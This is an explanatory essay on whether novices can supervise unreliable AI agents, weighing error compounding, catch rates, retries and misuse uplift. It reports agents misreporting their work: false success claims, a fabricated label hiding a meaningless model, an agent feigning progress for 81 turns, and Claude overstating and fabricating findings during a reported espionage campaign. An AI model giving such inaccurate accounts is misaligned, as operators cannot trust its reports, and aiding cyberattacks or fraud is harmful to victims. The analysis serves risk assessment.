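# Novices supervising unreliable AI agents whose work they cannot check

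## Why it matters who can check an agent's work

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a browser, a terminal or files. The agent's operator is the person who gives it a task and receives the result. Agents now write software and analyse data for people who could not do that work themselves. They also make mistakes and sometimes present failed work as finished. An expert can catch some of these mistakes, but a novice, meaning an operator without the skill to do the task or to judge whether the agent did it properly, often cannot. How much this limits what novices can achieve with agents is an open question, and it matters most when the novice intends harm.

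A harmless case from *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) shows the difficulty. In the paper's experiment on how professionals work with agents, a senior designer who knew little data science had thirty minutes to build a statistical model predicting which employees would leave a company. The designer needed only two messages to the agent. In one, the designer pasted in the whole brief and asked for a plan to fulfil it. In the other, the designer asked whether the prototype included every required output. The agent produced a notebook, a document that mixes code, results and commentary, and the graders found every required part in it.

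The model inside was meaningless. The data held no record of who had left, as stated in the brief, so the agent invented a substitute. It derived a "left the company" label from some columns of the data, then trained the model to predict that label from the same columns. This is like predicting who is tall from a table of heights. When an agent does this task unaided, the model's accuracy comes out at around 90% or better, but that figure doesn't measure how well the model predicts resignations. The designer did not notice the problem and afterwards could not explain how the model worked.

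Whether someone is a novice depends on the task. The designer had years of experience in design, and a data scientist would be the novice when judging a page layout. Working as a novice in this sense is common. According to an analysis that Ma and colleagues cite, 16.8% of ChatGPT use at work is for another occupation's tasks.

The designer's notebook is an example of a silent failure, one that produces no error message or other sign the operator would notice. A false success is a report that a task is complete when it is not. *Agon* (2026), a paper on an autonomous research system, reports that the system mistook a quick trial on five episodes for a finished result because the agent in charge relied on an encouraging summary and did not go back to the raw logs. Some false successes are easy to catch. If an agent reports that a website is live but the page will not load, anyone can see the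 problem. A working page is a visible outcome, a result that someone without expertise can judge. Many tasks have both a visible part and a hidden part. A product manager who asks an agent for a clickable prototype can click the buttons, but cannot tell by clicking whether the code behind them keeps customers' data safe.

### From advice to execution

Safety concerns about language models used to centre on harmful or inaccurate content, according to *How are AI agents used?* (2026), but agents widen the risks of misuse and mistakes as their autonomy and range of actions grow. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal paper on halting AI systems, describes the same change as risk moving from the informational domain to the operational and physical ones. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), from the International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety, lists the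 spread of autonomous agents and the growth of misuse among the past year's key developments.

A person who gets advice from a chatbot still has to carry it out, and tends to get stuck if they lack the background to follow the steps or the practical skill to perform them. An agent removes much of this barrier by performing the steps itself. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) argues that a chatbot that refuses to produce something harmful gives more protection than an agent that refuses to describe it but will carry out the equivalent action.

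The operator then lacks judgment more than knowledge. Ma and colleagues describe the human role as moving from doing the work to steering it, which means framing the problem, deciding what to delegate and verifying what comes back. The designer framed the problem by pasting in the brief and delegated everything, and only verifying the result required data science expertise.

People who do a task by hand also do a good deal of checking along the way. Someone building the attrition model unaided would have had to pick the column that recorded departures, and would have found that there was none. The agent's operator never has to look for that column. But judging a result can take far less skill than producing it (most diners can tell a burnt meal from a good one), so a novice can sometimes still check work they have delegated. This depends a great deal on how visible the outcome is.

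A novice may lack any of three abilities: noticing that something has gone wrong, finding the cause, and getting it repaired. People who do their own work need all three, but someone using an agent may need only the first. The operator whose web page will not load may have no idea why, but can tell the agent that it does not load, and the agent can then find the cause and fix it. The designer noticed nothing wrong and so had no fault to report to the agent. Asking whether the required parts were present could not reveal that one of them was meaningless.

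Noticing a problem is therefore probably the most important ability, though it is not always enough. Even if the designer had suspected the accuracy figure, better code could not have made up for data with no record of departures. Somebody would have had to find other data, or build the substitute label from separate information and defend that choice. The operator would also have had to recognise a sound repair when the agent offered one.

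### Why assessors of misuse care

People who assess the risk of AI misuse measure uplift, which is how much more a person can achieve with AI than with other available means. For harmful uses, *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) compares AI with open documents, search engines and ordinary software. An agent that gives a novice only what they could have found in an afternoon of searching provides no uplift, even if its output looks alarming. Researchers measure the difference with uplift studies, in which some people attempt a task with an AI system and others without one.

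Novices feature prominently in these assessments. OpenAI has committed to tracking whether its models give "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices trying to create biological threats, and Anthropic has made a similar pledge about individuals and weapons of mass destruction. In 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to such novices, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The report summarises the evidence on AI risks with guidance from more than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations.

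Who can check an agent's work matters because it may limit how many people can use agents to do harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a thousand people want to commit some harmful act and ten of them have the skill. If agents help only people who can check the work, those ten get faster, but the number of capable people stays at ten. If agents also enable every novice to succeed, the number rises to a thousand. If agents succeed for novices only one time in ten, and the 990 novices each try once, about 99 will succeed, compared with ten experts if each succeeds once. Where novices far outnumber experts, even unreliable agents can therefore greatly increase the number of people who can do harm.

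An agent's uncorrected errors cap the uplift it can give an operator, and this cap is called the reliability limit. If the limit is low for novices, defenders can concentrate on the few people who already have expertise, but if it is high, defenders have to rely more on controlling access to the agents.

Bengio and colleagues define a reliable AI system as one that consistently performs its intended function under the conditions it was designed for. They treat unreliability mainly as a safety problem for legitimate users. They argue that agents pose greater reliability risks because agents act autonomously and affect other systems directly, which leaves people fewer chances to intervene before an error does damage. New training methods and access to tools make failures less likely, but no combination of methods yet ensures the reliability that critical uses require.

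The chapter on cyberattacks by Bengio and colleagues shows the same weakness protecting the public. Autonomous attacks remained limited because AI systems could not reliably carry out long sequences of steps. The systems issued irrelevant commands, lost track of where they were and failed to recover from simple errors unless a person stepped in. People therefore stayed involved, breaking large operations into manageable parts and intervening when the AI went wrong, which takes more skill than a novice has. These observations rest on evidence up to late 2025, and agents have improved a great deal since, so they are a better guide to how the limit works than to where it now lies.

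Bengio and colleagues describe a continuing debate about biological and chemical risks, over whether some harmful AI capabilities mainly make existing experts more efficient or enable people with little prior knowledge. Direct evidence is scarce. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* reports a lack of uplift experiments on harmful tasks and warns against inferring the answer from benign ones, where the standards of success are open and researchers care about the average user. Misuse assessors care about the determined user, who may have a grievance and months to act on it, whereas the designer spent half an hour on a low-stakes task.

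### An older question about automation

People supervised machines whose work they could not judge long before AI agents existed. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes process plants and aircraft cockpits where automatic systems had taken over control and people stayed to monitor them. Bainbridge used "irony" to mean an outcome directly opposite to what one would expect. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) still uses the word in her sense, for a solution that increases the problem it was meant to reduce.

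In the plants Bainbridge described, designers automated what they could and left the human operator with whatever remained, chiefly monitoring the system and taking over when it failed. These operators could recognise trouble because they had spent years controlling the process by hand. Bainbridge worried that automated systems were "riding on their skills", and that nobody could expect later generations of operators to have those skills. She argued that people develop knowledge of a process by using that knowledge and getting feedback on whether it worked, and that they retain little from classroom teaching without practice. Operators of an automated plant lose that practice but still need the knowledge.

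She then asked whether an unskilled person could do the monitoring, and found several problems. Even a highly motivated person can watch a display for only about half an hour if little happens on it. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The designer's question about the list of required outputs was a similar check. In complex operations the monitor also has to know what correct behaviour looks like, which takes special training or special displays. And if a computer has the job because it decides better than a person, the person cannot verify its decisions one by one and can only judge whether they seem acceptable overall. Bainbridge called that an impossible task. She also wrote that automatic control can "camouflage" a fault by compensating for it until the trouble is out of hand, and concluded that automatic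 systems "should fail obviously". An agent that fills a gap in the data with an invented label hides the fault in the way she warned against.

Her concern about lost practice has reappeared with AI. *From More to Better* (2026) warns that AI may automate the tasks through which junior data scientists have traditionally learned judgment, so that an analyst can get a working query but not sense when its result is misleading. It cites an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which AI assistance impaired developers' conceptual understanding, code reading and debugging when they were learning an unfamiliar programming library. Existing skills can also fade. Bengio and colleagues cite a clinical study in which doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6% lower after several months of working with it.

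The comparison with agents is imperfect, and only some of the differences help the novice. Bainbridge was thinking of processes where one failure may be a catastrophe, but many agent tasks can be retried, and a person who means harm may not mind a few failed attempts. Her operators could ask a more experienced colleague for help, whereas a novice with a criminal purpose has fewer people to ask. The agent itself can perhaps give that help, which no control system could do in 1983.

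There are three competing views of what this means for novices. The first is that agents' errors limit what novices can do, because long tasks go wrong in ways that only a skilled operator can notice and fix. The second is that novices often don't need checking skill, because they can see the outcome or can keep trying. The third is that agents will take over the checking, so the operator's lack of judgment will matter less and less.

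## The view that agents' errors limit what novices can achieve

This view applies even to agents that rarely make mistakes. Such an agent will still make some in a long task, and any that the operator cannot recognise will stay in the result.

### How small errors add up

Suppose a task has T steps and the agent gets each one wrong with probability e. If a single mistake ruins the result, the agent succeeds with probability (1 − e)^T. An agent that gets 98% of its steps right would then complete a 50-step task only about 36% of the time (0.98^50). Even for an agent that gets 99% of its steps right, the chance of success drops below half at 69 steps.

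In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) found that a constant chance of failure per minute of human working time explained agents' results fairly well on 170 tasks, mainly in software, cybersecurity and reasoning. If this pattern holds, doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has a 25% chance of getting through Monday's and Tuesday's. An agent's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Under the same pattern, an agent's time horizon at 99% success is about a seventieth of its time horizon at 50%.

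### Adding an operator who checks

An operator's catch rate, d, is the share of the agent's errors that the operator notices and gets repaired. With an operator, a step spoils the result only if the agent gets it wrong and the operator misses the mistake, which happens with probability e(1 − d). The chance of success becomes (1 − e(1 − d))^T.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that an expert catches 80% of errors and a novice 10%. With the same agent and the same 2% error rate, the chances of success are:

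| Steps in the task | No supervision | Novice (d = 10%) | Expert (d = 80%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 83% | 96% |
| 50 | 36% | 40% | 82% |
| 200 | 2% | 3% | 45% |

On a ten-step task, the novice succeeds nearly as often as the expert. At 50 steps the expert succeeds twice as often, and at 200 steps about 17 times as often.

The formula also gives the length of task at which each operator succeeds half the time. Setting (1 − e(1 − d))^T equal to ½ and taking logarithms gives T = ln ½ / ln(1 − e(1 − d)). For small x, ln(1 − x) is close to −x, so T is about ln 2 / (e(1 − d)), or roughly 173 steps for the expert and 38 for the novice. An unsupervised agent would manage about 35, so the novice's checking adds very little.

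Learning just enough to check an agent's work a bit better doesn't help the novice much either. Raising the novice's catch rate from 10% to 50% extends the task from 38 steps to 69, still well short of the expert's 173. Raising the expert's catch rate from 80% to 90% extends the task to 347 steps. Most of the gain comes at high catch rates, where the few remaining misses matter most.

The expert also keeps the same relative lead when the agent improves. The ratio between the two lengths is (1 − 0.1)/(1 − 0.8), or 4.5, which does not depend on e. If the error rate halves, both operators can attempt tasks twice as long, so the expert's tasks can still be 4.5 times as long as the novice's.

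But a constant ratio is less comforting than it sounds, because people worried about misuse care about what a novice can do, not only about how far the novice trails an expert. On a harmful task of 200 steps, the novice succeeds 3% of the time with a 2% error rate, but 70% of the time with a 0.2% error rate. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) points out that once accuracy per step is high, a small further gain greatly increases the length of task a model can finish. So the reliability limit holds only for tasks that are long relative to the agent's error rate, and novices can complete longer tasks as agents improve.

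### Why silent failures hurt novices most

Both experts and novices are less likely to catch silent failures, because nothing prompts them to look. An expert can still look for them by asking where a number came from or trying a case with a known answer, but a novice seldom knows what to ask.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) describes a run in which an agent at a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was stored, then copy the code and start a server. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and waited. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting for a reply, and it never copied anything. Each report looks like normal progress. An operator who knew such systems might have wondered about the delay, opened the chat log and seen who had received the question,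 but a novice would have had little reason to look.

Errors like this can stay hidden for a long time. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) examines 619 failures by agents that operate ordinary computer programs. Of the errors that became explicit during the run, 60% did so only at the final step. The median delay between the mistake and the first explicit sign was 17 steps. An operator who waits for a sign will therefore often learn of the problem only when the work is finished, and may have to start again.

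Someone who searches the record of a run has a better chance of catching an error. Wang and colleagues applied a detailed annotation scheme to 95 failed runs of systems in which several agents work together. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. An expert could use this evidence, but a busy one might still miss it in the log. The annotator was also an AI model, and a sample of only failed runs cannot show how often agents correct their own mistakes.

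Measurements of people at work suggest that the expert's 80% catch rate in the worked example may be too high. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) reports who caught which errors when a person and a team of AI agents ran three experiments together. The person detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the subordinate agents' errors. In one case that shows what expertise can add, the person noticed that the measurement positions were falling on a 0.05 mm grid although the settings allowed 0.01 mm steps, and an agent then corrected the code. These percentages probably understate the person's ability, since the other agents were also looking for errors and would have caught some first. Still, if an expert's catch rate were 26%, the expert would reach only 47 steps at even odds, compared with the novice's 38, and this view would be much weaker.

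More frequent checking helps only people who can judge what they see. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, had 48 people supervise agents and repair their mistakes. Asking for confirmation at chosen intermediate points, instead of only at the end, cut the average completion time by 13.54%, and 39 of the 48 preferred it. The tasks in the preliminary study behind this design included booking travel and filling an online shopping cart, which most adults can assess. With more checkpoints, novices who cannot assess the work are only asked more often to approve something they do not understand.

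### The 2025 espionage campaign

The best-known real case behind this view is a spying operation that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group used the company's model Claude against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets, reviewed findings and approved each move to the next stage. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator spent two to ten minutes on review. In a shorter public summary, Anthropic said that people needed to intervene at perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign.

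Claude frequently overstated its findings to these operators and occasionally fabricated data. It reported login details that did not work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The group therefore had to check everything Claude reported, which Anthropic called "an obstacle to fully autonomous cyberattacks".

Some of these errors would be easier for a novice to notice than others. Finding out that login details do not work takes little skill, because anyone can try them. Recognising that a supposed secret is public knowledge requires some familiarity with the subject, so a novice could easily mistake such a finding for a success.

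Skilled people also did much of the work before the agents started. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that building the software framework around Claude was the hardest part and took a lot of human work (*China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*). He estimated that the operation would otherwise have needed a team of about ten, and said that it still needed a human operator. The published diagram of the attack shows at least four points where a person checked Claude's output or sent it back to do more. The need for skilled people to build the framework is a somewhat different limit from the one in the formula, because they could pass the finished framework to people who could never have made it. Anthropic concluded that less experienced groups could now potentially carry out large attacks of this kind.

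Several outside researchers doubted how autonomous the campaign had been. Dan Tentler, a co-founder of the security company Phobos Group, wanted to see logs and asked why the attackers got what they wanted from the models 90% of the time when other users did not. Bob Rudis of the security firm GreyNoise accepted that AI sped up the work of attackers, but only a tiny fraction of them. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*, which quotes both, also points out that Anthropic applied the 80–90% figure to "tactical operations" in one document and to the whole campaign in another. These claims may differ in substance, since choosing targets and building the framework might not count as tactical work.

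Others complained about missing detail. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, objected that Anthropic had given outsiders little they could verify and that existing tools could already do what it described. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, praised Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but said that nobody outside the company knew how often people had to intervene or how reliable the outputs were.

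If Anthropic overstated the AI's share of the work, skilled people did more of it, and the campaign supports the reliability limit more strongly. But the missing detail also weakens the evidence about errors. Anthropic did not report how many false findings Claude produced or how many of them the operators caught, so nobody can calculate e or d from the case. The campaign shows that a capable group of professionals found validation necessary, but it does not include a novice who tried the same thing and failed.

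The remark about an obstacle also describes agents as they were in late 2025. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (September 2026) covered an intrusion in which AI agents compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours and troubleshot problems without an operator. The attacker had broken into an organisation's systems before starting the agents, so was probably not a novice either.

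### What cybersecurity experts expected

Because so few cases are documented, some researchers have asked experts to estimate what AI adds. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built models of nine kinds of attack. Of the 43 cybersecurity experts they approached, nine agreed to give estimates for one model, which covered ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. In these attacks, criminals lock a victim's data and demand payment. The experts estimated how AI systems of increasing ability would change the criminals' chances at each stage, discussed their reasons and then estimated again.

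The attackers they were judging in the scenario were a crime group of about ten people with around $1 million, not novices. The group is in the middle of a five-level scale that runs from amateurs to the most capable states.

For the other attack models, Murray and colleagues used simulated experts, five personas played by the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also ran these personas on the ransomware scenario to compare them with the human participants. The simulated experts expected limited uplift at the stage of getting into a company's systems, partly because the AI would make frequent errors requiring human intervention. They also argued that people would have to validate the AI's output, which would limit how many attacks a group could run at once. But they expected AI to help with troubleshooting and to make technical knowledge available to every member of the group.

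According to Murray and colleagues' summary, the human experts mostly had other reasons for doubt. Some said the main barrier to joining the ransomware trade is not technical, citing one criminal organisation that demanded a one-bitcoin deposit from new partners. Others said that repeated trial and error could raise alarms, or that an established group already has the necessary skill. Those who expected more uplift replied that technical work takes up most of the criminals' time, and that AI could raise the weaker groups' chances even if it did nothing for the strongest. Overall, the human experts expected a much larger increase in risk than the simulated experts did, in places more than ten times as large.

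So the objection about errors has a weaker source than it may seem. An AI model playing a security expert can make a reasonable argument, but its agreement is not backed by experience. Murray and colleagues also advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers.

Their other eight models give this view mixed support. In two of the nine, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, AI at the level of late 2025 lowered the expected harm. The simulated experts said the tools would create friction and could mislead their users. Murray and colleagues attribute part of the drop to an artifact of the method, because the simulated experts often gave narrower ranges than the original estimates. Risk rose most in the scenario with the least skilled attackers, amateurs who send fraudulent emails. Those amateurs have fewer stages to complete, and novices in the worked example also do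 best on short tasks. Agents' errors therefore give the public little protection against harms that take only a few steps.

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), an earlier pilot study with human experts, records a disagreement about how much AI would help people with limited skill. One group reasoned that many cybercriminals lack technical ability, so an AI model that can solve hard technical problems would help them a great deal. The other group thought real operations are messy and full of interconnected problems, and that using an AI model effectively is itself a rare skill.

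The seven participants were asked to assume that a model could solve a given test problem, and then to estimate the criminals' chance of success. For the easiest problem, all of their final estimates lay between 25.5% and 30%. For the fourth of the five problems, three experts ended at 55–60% and two at 33%. Seven people are too few for a firm conclusion, and they were judging AI systems that solve problems for people, not agents that work autonomously for long periods, as agents now do. But the argument made by the two experts at 33% comes close to the view in this section, because if supervision is a scarce skill, giving someone a better model does not give them that skill.

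### What the arithmetic takes for granted

The formula gives every step the same risk of error, but real tasks tend to have a few hard parts. Suppose 48 of the 50 steps never go wrong and the other two go wrong half the time, which keeps the average at one error per task. The unsupervised agent's chance of success falls from 36% to 25% and the novice's from 40% to 30%, but the expert's falls only from 82% to 81%. A novice who knows which two steps are risky and can get help with just those could still do better than if the risk were spread evenly.

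It also treats errors as independent. An agent that forms a wrong belief early may make several mistakes because of it, so errors can come in bunches. If they came five at a time at the same average rate, a bunch would begin at 0.4% of steps. An unsupervised agent would get through 50 steps without a mistake 82% of the time, as often as the expert's agent succeeds in the worked example. Since 2025, Ord has moved towards the view that failure rates decline as a task goes on, although *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that comparing success across tasks of different lengths cannot establish this.

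The formula also simplifies by using a single catch rate for every kind of error and by assuming that operators never damage good work by "correcting" it. A novice who does that could make the result worse than if the agent had worked alone.

The most pessimistic assumption is that any uncaught error makes the whole task fail. Murray and colleagues assume something similar. Attackers in their model must succeed at every stage, though there are sometimes alternative routes through a stage. They call this a first-order approximation that ignores partial success. In practice, some errors do no harm, and agents find and repair some of their own. If only one error in ten were both serious and left unrepaired by the agent, the novice's 38 steps would rise to about 385, even if the novice learned nothing about checking the work.

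## The view that novices can succeed without checking the work

The success rates in the worked example are for one attempt at one task, by an operator who needs that attempt to contain no uncaught errors. Many operators are in an easier position, where even a novice can succeed without catching any errors along the way. Some can see at the end whether the result works, some can try again if it doesn't, and others have so many possible targets that they can fail with most of them and still reach their goal.

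### Outcomes that anyone can judge

A person who can judge the finished result doesn't need to know which of 50 steps went wrong. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026), a study of posts on cybercrime forums, quotes a harmless case that shows how little judgment this can take. A forum user wanted a script that would download emails from a server and return a list of their subject lines. The user spent an hour trying ten scripts found online, none of which did quite the right job, and then asked ChatGPT, which wrote one that worked the first time. The user judged all eleven scripts by whether they returned the right list.

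*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) rates tasks by how hard and costly it is to validate the outcome. Its easy examples are mathematical proofs and formally verified code, which a computer can check, and its hard example is open-ended research. A task can be easy to validate in this sense even if a novice can't see whether it succeeded. A novice can accept a proof checker's verdict that a proof is valid, but may not be able to tell whether it proves the right theorem.

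Harmful aims can have outcomes that are easy to see. Herley (2016) points out in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* that an attacker who only wants recognition may need just a defaced web page. A thief can see whether the money has arrived. Such people also have little reason to care whether the work is tidy or would survive an audit, so some of the hidden faults that trouble a legitimate user don't matter to them.

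### Trying again

If an agent succeeds with probability p on each attempt and the attempts are independent, all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^n. The unsupervised agent in the worked example completed a 50-step task 36% of the time, so five attempts would produce at least one success 89% of the time. Four attempts would give 83%, slightly better than the 82% for the expert's single supervised attempt. At 200 steps the agent's chance per attempt is 1.76%, and it takes 34 attempts to match the expert's 45%, which is a lot of work for a person but perhaps not for software that runs unattended.

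Succeeding at least once in several attempts is a much lower standard than most businesses need. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of an agent that rebooks a flight correctly 70% of the time. The agent has about a 97% chance of getting at least one of three attempts right, but only a 34.3% chance of getting all three right. A travel company has to worry about the 34.3%, because each of its passengers needs a flight. Someone who can keep trying until one attempt works can rely on the 97%.

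The operator still has to recognise the attempt that worked. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, distinguish the chance that at least one attempt is correct, which keeps rising with more attempts, from the chance of picking out a correct one, which may not rise. An operator who cannot check the answers could choose the agent's most common one, but if that answer is wrong, further attempts make the operator more likely to choose it. A novice who asks five times how much tax is due and gets the same figure four times will feel reassured whether or not the figure is right.

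Attempts also tend to fail for the same reasons. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) describes an extreme case in which a model always succeeds on half of its tasks and always fails on the rest. Its average success rate is 50%, so the formula predicts at least one success in two attempts on 75% of tasks. The true figure is 50%, however many attempts the model makes. If the chance of success, θ, varies between tasks, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − E[(1 − θ)^n], where E is the average over tasks. Bay and Yearick prove that this is never higher than the formula's prediction from the average success rate. As n grows, the chance of at least one success approaches the share of tasks that the model can do at all.

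Repeated attempts can help much less than they would if each attempt were independent. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave AI models 507 simulated business tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim, and ran each task 20 times. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 58% of attempts. At that rate, two independent attempts per task would have produced at least one success on 83% of tasks. After 20 actual attempts, Astra had completed only 71% of tasks at least once and had never completed the other 147. Kimi-K3, which anyone can download, succeeded on a similar share of attempts (57%) but completed 94% of tasks at least once in 20 attempts.

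Astra was more consistent than Kimi-K3. It completed 231 tasks on every attempt, compared with 68 for Kimi-K3, so retrying helps it less. To get past one of Astra's 147 failures, an operator would have to change something, perhaps by giving the task to a different model. A novice can do that as easily as an expert, so shared causes of failure are a weaker objection when several capable agents are available.

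Most of the benefit of retrying may also come early. In a test reported in *CUA-SWE* (2026), an agent completed 11 of 29 game-building tasks on its first attempt. A second attempt at each task brought the total to 17, and a third brought it to 18.

Retrying was easier in Li and colleagues' benchmark tests than it would be in a real office, because they restored the original records before each attempt. In 43% of the roughly 80,000 failed attempts they analysed, the agent had made some extra, unintended change that someone in a real company would have had to find and undo. About 81% of the failures ended cleanly after the agent had changed records, so an operator could easily have mistaken them for finished work and seen no reason to try again.

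### Choosing among many targets

*LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attackers who put great effort into one valuable target, such as a bank, from those who seek small gains from millions of victims. A 98% failure rate would ruin most plans against a single bank, but an operator with 1,000 targets can tolerate it, because a 2% chance of success against each gives an expected 20 successes.

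The expected number of successes stays at 20 even if the attempts fail for shared reasons, because expected values add up regardless, but the result becomes much less predictable. If the attempts are independent, the chance of no success at all is about two in a billion. If a single flaw determines whether all 1,000 succeed or fail together, the operator has a 98% chance of no successes and a 2% chance of a thousand. Those are poor odds for one novice, but the public is still at risk if hundreds of novices each try.

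Twenty successes may also cost more than they bring in. Herley argues that attackers who want money must cover the cost of all their attempts, including failures. At a 2% success rate, each success has to bring in more than 50 times the cost of an attempt. The costs include finding suitable victims and turning access into money. Turning access into money is often the hard part because banks can reverse most fraudulent transactions once they discover them. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) uses similar reasoning to explain why most internet users get through a year unharmed even though so many attacks are possible.

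Herley wrote before AI agents, and his argument is now somewhat weaker. He treated any human effort needed for each victim as a cost that rises with the number of victims. Agents can now do much of that work, and Carlini and colleagues argue that AI makes some attacks economically viable for the first time. The need for profit also doesn't restrain someone who has a grievance and doesn't care about money. However, turning access into money may still be hard, and large-scale attempts still alert defenders.

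When a failed attempt can expose the operator, that risk may matter more than the expense of retrying. Suppose each failure has a 5% chance, an invented figure, of exposing the operator and ending the effort. If the agent succeeds with probability p on each attempt, the operator's chance of succeeding before being exposed is p / (p + 0.05(1 − p)). That chance is 92% if the agent succeeds on 36% of attempts, but only 29% if it succeeds on 2%. Retrying therefore makes up for an unreliable agent much less well when failures are dangerous, and some tasks allow only one attempt.

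### Whether people adopt unreliable tools

A novice can benefit from retries only if they are willing to use a tool that often fails. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) discusses the possibility that attackers will mostly avoid AI agents. On this view, attacks often require stealth and discipline, so attackers may not want to depend on systems that are costly, unpredictable or "prone to failure".

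Zhuo and colleagues reply that when automation substantially lowers costs, people tend to adopt it quickly even if it works badly. They give the example of phishing kits, ready-made packages for tricking people into giving up passwords, which were unreliable at first but still worthwhile for criminals who used them on a large scale. An agent that automates only part of an attacker's work can also change which attacks are worth attempting.

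The history offers some support, but it favours tools that caught on, because unreliable tools that criminals tried and abandoned leave less of a record. Zhuo and colleagues also focus on an attacker who is technically sophisticated and short of labour, and who can therefore tell a useful failure from a useless one and adjust the tool. Their argument gives good reason to expect skilled attackers to tolerate unreliable agents, but it does not show that a novice would get the same benefit.

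Forum posts since then support the prediction about adoption. Hughes and colleagues, whose data run to July 2026, found that forum members began widely adopting Claude for coding that January, amid complaints about faulty and hard-to-maintain results. They concluded that only people who already had skills were using such tools effectively. Before 2026, members had used language models mainly for get-rich-quick schemes and low-level fraud, many of which already depended on automation and had such low individual success rates that one more failure mattered little.

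Criminals may use AI less in the later stages of a crime. *All the Pieces Matter!* (2026), an analysis of fraud discussions on the underground forum Dread, counted more than 1,000 mentions of AI, of which only 8 concerned carrying out the fraud or extracting the money. Such counts are an uncertain measure of actual use, because people who find something that works may prefer not to post about it.

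### Which tasks allow it

Whether a novice can succeed without checking the work depends largely on whether someone without expertise can see if the result is right, and whether they can easily try again if it isn't. Everyday tasks include all four combinations of these conditions.

| Task | Is the outcome visible? | Is retrying cheap? | Position of a novice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a website load | Yes | Yes | Can keep trying until it works |
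| Emailing every customer | Yes | No | Can see a mistake, but cannot unsend the email |
| Preparing a tax return | No | Yes | Can produce many versions without knowing which is right |
| Designing a bridge | No | No | Needs an engineer to check the design before anyone builds it |

Easy retries are of little use for the tax return, because the novice may not learn of an error until the tax office writes, perhaps years later. A bridge design is worse. The agent can draw another one in minutes, but the novice can't tell from the drawing whether the bridge will stand, and once the bridge is built, it is too late to try another design.

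People can sometimes move a task into an easier row. The novice with the customer email can send it to their own address first, so that a failed attempt does no harm. Tomašev and colleagues similarly distinguish drafting an email, which is reversible, from sending one. Making a hidden outcome visible is usually harder, because someone has to devise a test that separates good work from bad. But once an expert has written the test, a novice may be able to run it and read the result.

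Harmful tasks vary in the same way. Small frauds against many people resemble the website, since the novice can see whether the money arrives and can easily try again. Attempting mass harm with a biological or chemical weapon is probably closer to the bridge. A novice may have no safe way to find out whether the work has succeeded, and a failure could injure them or alert the police. The view that novices can succeed without checking is therefore strongest for small, numerous harms, and much weaker for the catastrophic ones that most worry people who assess misuse.

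## The view that agents will do the checking themselves

An expert can write a test that a novice only has to run. The third view is that agents will write the tests too. An agent that tests its own work and fixes whatever fails would supply the judgment its operator lacks. If agents can do this well, their unreliability will limit novices less and less as they improve, including novices who mean harm.

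The view starts from the idea that checking is often easier than doing, which the AI researcher Jason Wei calls the "asymmetry of verification" in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025). A sudoku takes a long time to solve, but anyone can check a finished grid. People can make checking easier by preparing for it, for instance with an answer key for a maths problem or thorough tests for a program. Wei's "verifier's law" adds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, because a model can learn from many attempts that a computer scores quickly.

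Wei also gives counterexamples. Checking somebody else's data-processing program can take as long as writing it, and a new diet takes seconds to propose but years to test. If his law holds and agents improve fastest where checking is easy, they will improve more slowly on tasks with hidden faults, where novices most need help.

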